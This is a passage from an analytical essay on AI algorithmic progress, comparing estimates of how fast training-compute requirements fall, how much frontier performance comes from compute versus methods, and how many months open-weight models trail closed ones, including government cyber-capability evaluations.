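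All of those recipes and collections are public, so a group with a few chips could have achieved the whole fifteenfold gain. Patel and Han warn that the gain may not carry over to large models. A small model has little capacity, so it needs carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from almost any text. They also think newer recipes mainly helped by making very large runs possible, because they prevent crashes and memory problems that never arise at 10^19 FLOP.

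Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, offers a broader accounting. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, come to less than a factor of 10. Everything else goes into four other groups:

- Methods that let models handle long texts, which he thinks very important but cannot quantify.
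- Engineering that gets more out of particular chips. This may be worth a factor of 20 over a careless first attempt, but it has a ceiling, because a chip cannot be more than 100% busy. Each new generation of hardware also requires much of the work again.
- Better data, including text from paid experts and from stronger models.
- Changes that make a model more useful without making it cheaper to train, such as training it to reason at length or to follow instructions.

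Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and he takes many of his figures from Gundlach and colleagues, so his agreement with them is not independent support. He checks the accounting against nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2's benchmark performance. Karpathy puts the cost of training it at $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests this 600-fold fall might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. He chose the factors to fit the total, but the one for data is close to what Patel and Han later measured. Anyone can rent the chips and download the rest, so a hobbyist can now train a model that matches GPT-2. The experiments with small models cannot show whether the same will be true of much better models.

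### How much compute it takes to find a method

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), a MIRI study, lists 36 inventions that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models, used in training them or their predecessors. Barnett selected methods that developers had used, regardless of how often other researchers cited them. For each method, he estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips, because some methods need many chips for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a way of splitting a model's memory across machines, took negligible total compute to develop but needed hardware equivalent to about 50 Nvidia H100 chips.

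All the experiments in the original Transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which eight H100s at peak speed could repeat in less than an hour and a half. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but it was already easy to see in these small runs. On Sanderson and colleagues' reading of the original translation results, the basic Transformer matched a rival that had used over 20 times as much compute. By contrast, the Chinchilla correction took researchers two years to find. Byrnes suggests that this was because the gain was small until training runs became huge, and because testing for it meant paying for many very large runs.

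Barnett then estimated that researchers could still have developed about half of the inventions with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight H100s. He concludes that such limits alone would not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, among inventions that needed a significant amount of compute, the requirement grew 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If that growth continues to 2028, inventions of this kind will require medians of 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s.

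The inventory gives a minor tweak the same weight as the Transformer, so half of the inventions may not amount to half of the progress. The compute figures also leave out most failed experiments, which papers rarely report and which may have used much more compute than the successful ones. Closed developers' unpublished methods are missing too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has claimed that every frontier company regularly finds methods that save compute, mostly by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. Outsiders can't check this or learn how much compute the discoveries took. On the other hand, researchers with little compute would probably have used it more economically, so some inventions above the limit might have been possible below it.

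The largest omission may be the compute needed to confirm that an idea works. Barnett counts the compute used in the first paper on a method, but a developer about to start an expensive training run needs to know that the method still works at that size. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small runs and then fail in large ones. Other ideas would look worthless in small runs. For instance, training GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward and a weak model hardly ever succeeds.

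Researchers disagree about how much of an obstacle this is. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) argues that small groups will struggle to discover the most valuable methods. Josephson, who worked on the Sanderson study, attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to compute-dependent methods. Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of automating AI research, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer organisations can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains and far more than an independent researcher can use.

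Davidson's objection is a good argument against the claim that discovery requires frontier runs, but it gives much less support to the idea that anyone can take part. A university with eight H100s could have invented the Transformer and many of the other methods in Barnett's inventory, but it would usually need someone richer to test whether they work at scale.

### If AI systems do the research

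So far, clever researchers have been able to make up for some lack of compute. That may change if AI agents come to do most of the research, because agents need chips for their own reasoning as well as for their experiments. A company with a hundred times as many chips could then run a hundred times as many equally good researchers, and its rivals could not make up the difference by hiring a few brilliant people.

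How strong this effect would be depends on whether extra research effort can replace extra compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this from data on AI companies and gets opposite answers from two models. In the first, effort and compute are good substitutes, so many automated researchers could make fast progress with a fixed stock of chips. In the second, which assumes that experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs, substitution is close to zero, so more researchers achieve little without more chips. The data are too limited to decide between the models.

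Much of the debate is about whether automating AI research would make progress accelerate, with better AI finding methods that produce still better AI. In the standard model, it would if doubling the total research effort to date more than doubles efficiency. Existing estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Epoch AI argues that they are also flawed, because they credit researchers with gains that came from using the Transformer in ever larger training runs. If compute stopped growing, those gains would stop too, however many agents were at work. Epoch AI therefore considers a runaway acceleration less likely than before, without ruling it out. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for such an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

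Automated research could concentrate AI development even without a runaway. If agents speed up discovery only moderately, the companies with the most chips still get the most from them, and they can keep the results secret. The main exception would be research that needs only small experiments. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han cite, notes that many past improvements in training data are the kind that automated researchers could find by trying different data and measuring the results. A modest group could run many such tests at 10^19 FLOP if it had access to a capable agent, though its findings would be useful for larger models only if they still held there.

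## What statistics on released models show about compute and know-how

Data on released models can show roughly how much a better method helps in models as large as the ones developers sell, which small training experiments cannot. Researchers look up each model's release date, benchmark scores and training compute, then estimate the catch-up rate and how much of the best models' lead comes from compute and how much from know-how.

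The compute figures are the weakest part of the data because leading closed developers seldom publish them. Epoch AI, for instance, lists Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but it estimated that number from the model's benchmark scores. Using such entries to study how compute affects benchmark scores would therefore be circular.

### Three estimates of the catch-up rate

The usual figure for the catch-up rate used to be a factor of 3 per year. It comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the estimate that Gundlach's group tried to trace to particular inventions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their result as a halving of the compute needed for a fixed level of performance every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3). That is a 2.7-fold fall each year (1.8 to 6.3).

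This estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions, use tools or reason at length. It also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. One of its authors now calls that assumption clearly false in an essay for Epoch AI. If the developers with the most compute also had the best methods, we cannot tell from the statistics which of the two raised the scores. Parker Whitfill argues that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

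In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6. They first had to deal with the short life of benchmarks, which are too hard for old models and too easy for new ones. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, by assuming that

*score = σ(α × (M − D))*

Here *M* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α* sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and *σ* is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting this formula to all the scores at once puts every model on the same capability scale, even models that never took the same test.

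The next step relates capability to training compute *C*:

*M = k × ln C + b*

*k* is how much capability rises with extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. To find *k*, the group compared small and large models within three generations of Meta's Llama, since Meta used the same recipe throughout each generation. *k* averaged 0.168. Among models that were the world's best at release, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

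These results depend on *k*, which is estimated from only 12 models. The first two Llama generations give rates of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it. When they tracked the models with the best methods at each date (the highest *b*) instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9.

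In the same month, MIRI published a much higher estimate by Aaron Scher, who used a simpler procedure. He picked a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and found each model that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. He then fitted a line to those models to estimate how fast the compute fell. He repeated this for scores at five-point intervals, using models from March 2023 to September 2025. The median rate was 16. The average, weighted by his own judgement, was 57, which he rounds to 60. He expected a rate of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

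The average is so far above the median mainly because of one score threshold. The yearly rates were 17, 26 and 17 at scores of 30, 35 and 40, but 30,000 at 45. The first model to reach 45 was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with an estimated tenth of the compute. As Scher points out, nobody had made training ten times more efficient in a week. Epoch AI gives a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute, which works out to a 240-million-fold improvement per year.

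### Why the estimates differ

*A Rosetta Stone* also tries drawing lines, in an appendix. The results range from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, and the paper calls them unreliable because there are so few data. Scher replies that the paper's main method rests on even fewer data, from 12 Llama models. Both criticisms seem right. The estimates disagree partly because of noise and partly because they measure different things.

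The estimates differ in how much of the gain from post-training they include. Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on science and mathematics benchmarks. The 2024 estimate includes none of this gain, and the two newer ones include some of it. However, a model that reasons at length uses more inference compute in place of training compute. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The newer one came out seven and a half months later, took about a tenth of the compute to train and scored higher, but it costs more to use because it writes far more text before it answers.

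Distillation also complicates these estimates, because studies usually count only the student's training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute, and one such success can look like several years of better methods. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models. Scher kept them because followers will use whatever models exist. That is reasonable for estimating how soon a capability spreads while the leaders keep selling access, but the resulting rate would be too high for a follower whom the leaders had shut out. The choice may matter less than this suggests, since Ho and colleagues got similar results when they put the distilled models back, but developers disclose too little for anyone to sort the models reliably.

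Errors in the data also raise the line-drawing method's estimates. The method picks the model with the least compute at each score, so it can pick models whose recorded compute is too low. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave a rate of 200 because of two wrong entries in the database. Developers also increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks, which makes newer models look more capable than they are. Epoch AI's essay treats this as a reason to lower estimates only slightly, because models are getting better at other tasks as well.

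The price of a fixed capability has also fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes part of that to cheaper hardware, pricing decisions and extra training compute used to make models cheaper to run. Scher cites a study that counted the full cost of running benchmarks and found declines by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, with better algorithms contributing about a factor of 3. He takes this as a small reason to lower his own estimate.

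### Rohin Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone*, publicly challenged Scher's result. He argued that it came mainly from Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had made up for poor methods with enormous amounts of compute. In his view, catching up with those models is easy and should be measured separately from catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

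Scher removed both models and ran the analysis again. The median stayed at 16, and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, but noted that this was a large fall for what was in effect the removal of one model.

Shah also thought the spread of the results showed that the method was unreliable. Depending on the score and on which models Scher included, the rate could be 1.15, 19,400 or several billion. Scher answered that he had no confidence in any particular number. He had previously believed the rate was 3, but most of the results were well above that, so he now expected it to be between 10 and 30. Shah agreed that 3 was too low.

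Scher and Shah did not settle how to treat reasoning models. Scher sees reasoning as another improvement in methods, like the adoption of the Transformer, and thinks inference is usually cheap enough to ignore. Shah objects that training compute is no longer a good proxy for the cost of getting a result, especially for the hardest tasks that models can usefully do. Shah's point matters for who can build and use a capable model, because a model that is cheap to train may still be expensive to run.

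The two then made forecasts, which were surprisingly close to each other. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 66 on the index after an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that by September 2026 somebody would have reached 65 with 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much. Shah predicted 3 × 10^23, about a thirteenth, and added that he expected this measure to exaggerate real progress.

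Other sources use different parts of the range. Epoch AI's essay gives a guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, uses values from 3 to 60. A rate of 10 to 20 looks reasonable for a follower who can learn from the leaders' models and whose success is measured on benchmarks, while 3 to 6 is safer for one who has to work alone.

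### Whether the same compute buys more each year

If the catch-up rate is high, with the compute needed for a given score falling sixfold a year, the best score at a fixed amount of compute should keep rising. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested this on thousands of open-weight models.

For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a curve relating models' scores to the pre-training compute of their base models, so that 98% of the models fell below it. They fitted the curve to models from one period and checked whether about 98% of the next period's models also fell below it. On four benchmarks, which test knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the error stayed within two percentage points. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models scored above the old curve. They then tested about 2,400 more models released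 up to March 2026. The old curves still held except in mathematics, where the improvement was mostly among models with a lot of compute.

These results are hard to reconcile with a general rate of 20 or 60, but they don't rule out a lower one. The first test compares neighbouring periods of about three months, and a sixfold yearly rate would amount to a factor of only 1.6 in that time. The leaderboard's procedure, which the group followed for the newer models, also scores the four stable benchmarks by which listed answer a model assigns the highest probability, so a model that has learned to reason at length can't do so.

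The difference between subjects is probably more informative than the stability. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best models with 13 billion parameters now reach 94% on the mathematics benchmark, up from 3% at the start of their data. On MMLU-Pro, which requires more factual knowledge, they reach 52%, up from 15%, and larger models keep a clear advantage. A small developer may therefore catch up quickly in mathematics while remaining far behind in knowledge. These estimates compare models with the same number of parameters, but developers may have trained the newer ones on much more text, so the estimates do not measure savings in compute.

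### What the rates imply for the lag

The table applies the lag formula to four of these rates to show how much the disagreement affects the lag. The middle two columns are for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, and the last is for a follower with a hundredth.

| Catch-up rate | Tenfold gap, follower's compute fixed | Tenfold gap, follower's compute grows fourfold a year | Hundredfold gap, follower's compute fixed |
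|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 11 months | 50 months |
| 6 | 15 months | 9 months | 31 months |
| 20 | 9 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| 60 | 7 months | 5 months | 13 months |

The compute of the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), so the third column, which assumes fourfold growth, describes a follower who keeps pace with the leaders' investment. For that follower, raising the rate from 3 to 60 shortens the lag by only six months. For a follower on a fixed budget, it shortens the lag by a year and a half, or by three years if the gap is a hundredfold.

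A follower's lag, the time it takes to reach the leader's present level, is most sensitive to the rate at the low end of the range. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, raising the rate from 3 to 6 shortens the lag by ten months, while raising it from 20 to 60 shortens it by two. Scher's full interval, from 2 to 200, corresponds to lags from 40 months down to 5 months.

### Compute and know-how in 809 models

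The catch-up rate describes how much the resources needed to reach an old capability fall, but not what puts a developer at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT, addresses both questions with data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

They estimate each model's training compute *C* as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens in its training data. With *y* as the model's score on MMLU-Pro, corrected for lucky guesses, they fit the equation

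*ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + model effect*

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which is 0 at a score of 50%, 1 at 73% and 2 at 88%. The equation splits it into four parts:

- Scale, the benefit of more compute. The estimate of *β* is 0.79, so ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds.
- Shared progress, which raises the scores of all developers' models from one period to the next.
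- The developer effect, or "secret sauce", by which one company's models do better than others with the same compute.
- The model effect, which is whatever remains.

Each effect can be expressed as an equivalent increase in compute. Models from the last of the three periods (July 2024 to March 2025) had log-odds 0.692 higher than equally large models from the first (October 2022 to September 2023). This shared progress was equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5. Microsoft used compute about 61 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently. Among models from the same company and period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

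Across all 809 models, compute accounts for only 32% of the differences in performance, and the model effect accounts for 47%. Compute's share is much larger at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model of the last. They summarise this as 80 to 90%. On difficult mathematics problems, compute's share is about 75%.

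Below the frontier, the compute needed to score at least 15% fell 50-fold among the ten major developers, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Half of that reduction came from shared progress and half from the companies' own methods. With small developers included, the compute needed fell almost 8,000-fold.

These numbers help explain the dispute over the catch-up rate. Shared progress of 7.5-fold over the roughly 19 months between the two periods is about 3.5-fold a year, close to the old estimate of 3. The 50-fold and 8,000-fold falls took at most 26 months, so they amount to at least 6-fold and 63-fold a year. The same dataset therefore gives rates close to the 2024, Epoch AI and MIRI estimates, depending on whether one looks at the average developer, the best of ten large companies or the most efficient model anyone has released.

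### How compute can dominate at the frontier and methods below it

The two findings are consistent because they compare different pairs of models. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the study's figure for compute rises 5,000-fold, while shared progress contributes a factor of 7.5. The extra compute is enough to explain the whole improvement. Between Flan-UL2 and Minitron 4B, performance hardly changes and compute falls, so better methods must have made up for the reduction.

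The way these models are selected makes the contrast larger. Rankings reward the highest score regardless of cost, so the companies that can spend the most usually come top, whereas the smallest model to reach 15% gets there by being unusually efficient.

Both findings fit Pilz and colleagues' account of who reaches new capabilities first. The study is much less reliable on how much compute contributes at the frontier.

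### Testing the frontier result

Llama 2 70B was the best model of its period in the study's data, but OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 four months earlier. At a growth rate of fourfold a year, the compute of the largest training runs would have grown about ninefold in the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. Much of the 5,000-fold increase therefore reflects how far Llama 2 was behind the frontier.

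The compute figure for GPT-4.5 also looks too high. Mertens and colleagues put it at 10^27.6 FLOP, using the website LifeArchitect.ai's estimates of the sizes of closed models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, the training would have used between 1 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26 FLOP, at most about a seventh of the study's figure.

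The estimate of shared progress also depends on *β*. The 0.79 figure comes from all 809 models, most of them small. Mertens and colleagues got 0.47 for the 61 largest models from major developers. In that group, shared progress is a factor of about 50 instead of 7.5.

The log-odds of a correct answer rose by 2.5 between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. The part due to compute changes a great deal with these two inputs:

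| GPT-4.5's training compute (FLOP) | *β* | Part of the 2.5 due to compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^27 | 0.79 | 2.9 |
| 1–6 × 10^26 | 0.79 | 1.7–2.3 |
| 4 × 10^27 | 0.47 | 1.7 |
| 1–6 × 10^26 | 0.47 | 1.0–1.3 |

In the first row, the study's own calculation, compute explains more than the entire improvement, and GPT-4.5 has to be treated as an inefficient model for its maker. In the last row, compute explains about half. The calculation is rough, because correcting the data would also change the fitted value of *β*. Still, a share of about half agrees with *A Rosetta Stone*, in which frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year and better methods alone would have added 0.3.

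Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, which makes DeepSeek-V3 the best model at the end of the period. Compute was again the largest factor. But their figure for DeepSeek-V3's compute, 10^25.8 FLOP, counts all of its 671 billion parameters. The model is a mixture-of-experts, and only 37 billion parameters are active for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Counting only those gives about 10^24.5 FLOP, 18 times less. DeepSeek-V3's log-odds exceed Llama 2's by 1.8. With the lower figure, compute would explain roughly 0.5 of that gap, and better methods would explain the rest. The same error may be why DeepSeek, known for low-cost training, comes out as the least efficient of the major developers.

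Another problem is that some methods, such as the Transformer, work better at large scale. The equation assumes that a better method multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor, so any additional gain in large runs would be counted as a benefit of compute. Mertens and colleagues checked whether *β* had risen over time. Their estimate rose from 0.64 to 0.80, but the uncertainty was too large to draw a conclusion.

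The data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues say that adding ten of them makes frontier progress depend less on scale, although scale remains the largest factor. A few months later, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was better than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that its final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training. But GPT-5 probably took more compute in total once experiments are included, and OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

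### What the developer effects contain

Mertens and colleagues find the largest developer effects for Microsoft and Nvidia, each with an efficiency advantage of about 61 times. These advantages may owe much to other models, because the study's definition of "secret sauce" includes teacher models. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on text from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model of its own and training what was left on the larger model's outputs. Mertens and colleagues don't count the compute used for GPT-3.5 or for Nvidia's larger model.

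The estimates for frontier companies are too imprecise to be very useful. OpenAI's models are estimated to be about ten times as efficient as those of small developers, but the margin of error runs from a fifth as efficient to more than 500 times as efficient. The 41-fold spread within companies probably overstates real differences in know-how, because it also includes any errors in the compute figures. Counting the inactive parameters of one mixture-of-experts model alone creates an 18-fold difference.

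The study also cannot show how long a company keeps its advantage. It estimates a single effect for each developer over the whole two and a half years, so a method that rivals copied after three months would look much the same as one they never discovered.

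## How far open-weight models trail the best closed models

Benchmark comparisons can show how long the best closed models keep their advantage over the best open-weight ones, which statistics on released models could not. Anyone can test an open-weight model, and nobody can withdraw the weights once they are published. But the developers of these models are not small. Z.ai, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, was worth about $65 billion in July 2026, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. A short lag therefore means that many people can soon run a capable model, but it doesn't mean that many people could have built it.

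### Distance in time and distance in score

A chart of capability against date can show one curve for the best closed model so far and another for the best open one. The lag is the horizontal distance between the curves, in months, and the vertical distance is the difference in score on a given day. If closed models start to improve faster, the same lag means a larger difference in score.

Epoch AI compares open-weight and closed models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Between January and late May 2026, open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11). A gap of 8 points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, so four months looks surprisingly short.

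Part of the explanation is the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Epoch AI re-estimates all the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This is a lenient test. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, but Kimi's interval, from 148.4 to 159.3, includes GPT-5.5's score. If Epoch AI required the open model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months.

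Differences in percentage points are harder to interpret, because they have to shrink as both models approach 100%. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, puts the closed models' average lead at 8.04 points in January 2024, 0.5 in August 2024, nearly zero in February 2025 and 3.3 in 2026, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*.

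### How the choice of date can reverse the trend

Each lag can be dated by the closed model's release or the open model's. An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Closed developers release a new leading model in months 1, 7, 13 and 19, and each model sets a record on two tests. Open models match each test A record after 4 months and each test B record after 12, so the true average lag is always 8 months. An analyst collects the data at the end of month 24.

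| Period | Closed model released | Open match on test A | Open match on test B | Average lag, dated by closed release | Average lag, dated by open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | 1 | 5 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| Months 7–12 | 7 | 11 | 19 | 8 | 4 |
| Months 13–18 | 13 | 17 | 25 (not yet) | 4 | 8 |
| Months 19–24 | 19 | 23 | 31 (not yet) | 4 | 8 |

The lag seems to halve if each match is dated by the closed model's release, because the open models that will take longest to match recent closed models haven't come out yet. It seems to double if each match is dated by the open model's release, because the record begins in month 1 and the first slow match can't appear until month 13. A longer record would fix the second problem, but only waiting will fix the first, so the open model's release is the better date to use when estimating the current lag.

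Even then, the average leaves out levels that no open model has reached. If closed models make a large jump, the measured lag won't reflect it until open models have caught up with everything before the jump. This may be happening with hacking skills. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps that Britain's AI Security Institute had seen. But in the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, open models had matched only closed models from February or earlier.

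The lag also grows between releases. An open model that is four months behind on its release day will be seven months behind three months later if no better open model has come out. Tests of brand-new open models therefore measure the lag at its lowest, while Epoch AI's 2026 figure is an average over every day in the period.

### The measurements

Several groups have measured the lag on different tasks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of the ECI for cyber skills. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Mozilla fitted curves to METR's time horizons. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. An independent comparison of 17 benchmarks recorded when a closed model and an open model first passed each of a series of scores.

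| Source and date | Tasks | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | Average over capability levels | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3), usually rounded to 3 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | 16 benchmarks in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro placed on a common scale with US models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, January to May 2026 | Average over days | 4 months |
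| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, mid-2026 | Nine public and eight private tests | First closed and first open model past each score | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Four fields | GLM-5.2 matched to the closest US model | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks and simulated networks | New open models matched to older closed ones | 4–7 months, against 6–10 for most of 2025 |
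| Tom's Hardware on Mozilla, September 2026 | METR time horizons | Fitted curves | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | Comparison of open and closed scores | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber version of the ECI | GLM-5.3 matched to the earlier closed frontier | 6–7 months |

CAISI's scale works much like the one in *A Rosetta Stone*, and a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time.

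The scale gives each model a single level of capability, which fits these results poorly. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied at 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems, but on PortBench, a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44%. The overall lag therefore depends on the mix of tests. CAISI gave each field equal weight, so in May a single set of abstract puzzles counted as much as all the mathematics tests together. Its July report on GLM-5.2 has no abstract reasoning field, so the fall in the lag from eight months to six may not be a real improvement.

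It is also unclear whether the lag is longer in cyber skills than in general ability. Epoch AI's figures suggest it is, but CAISI's July figures suggest the opposite.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

It is also uncertain whether the gap is growing or shrinking. UK AISI found a narrower gap in 2026 than in 2025, though its 2025 figure comes from internal tests. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and has grown since. Epoch AI's estimate rose from three months to four, which it describes as a slight widening. But four months is well within the earlier estimate's interval, and the two estimates use different kinds of average.

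The gap has also varied widely around Epoch AI's long-run average. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, while Meta's open Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model for part of 2024.

Extending a trend line is risky with a history like that. In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* fitted a line to the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and projected that the lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin didn't take this very seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

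Readers could make the same mistake with Mozilla's curves. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, around July 2027. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has called the report partly advocacy.

The choice of benchmarks can also create a trend. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark is tied to a particular period, so using one fixed set for all models is a mistake. A set from 2024 would mostly show open models solving the rest of that year's problems.

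### Tests of hacking skills

UK AISI's study is the most detailed of these measurements for a single field. It tested two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on short tasks and on simulated networks.

The short tasks cover skills such as finding software flaws, breaking encryption and working out what a program does without its source code. UK AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks to compare the results with those of older models. Of these, 18 suit a technical person with little security background, 25 someone with one to three years' experience, 19 need three to ten years and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex from February at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

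The main simulated network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines. Attacking it requires 32 steps in sequence, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, so overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models at cyber tasks even when it was new.

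This may be partly because small differences in reliability compound over a long task, as they do with METR's time horizons. A model that completes 99% of steps would finish a 32-step chain 72% of the time, and one that completes 97% would finish it only 38% of the time. UK AISI is more cautious, since it can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. It also treats the network results as weaker evidence because there are few networks.

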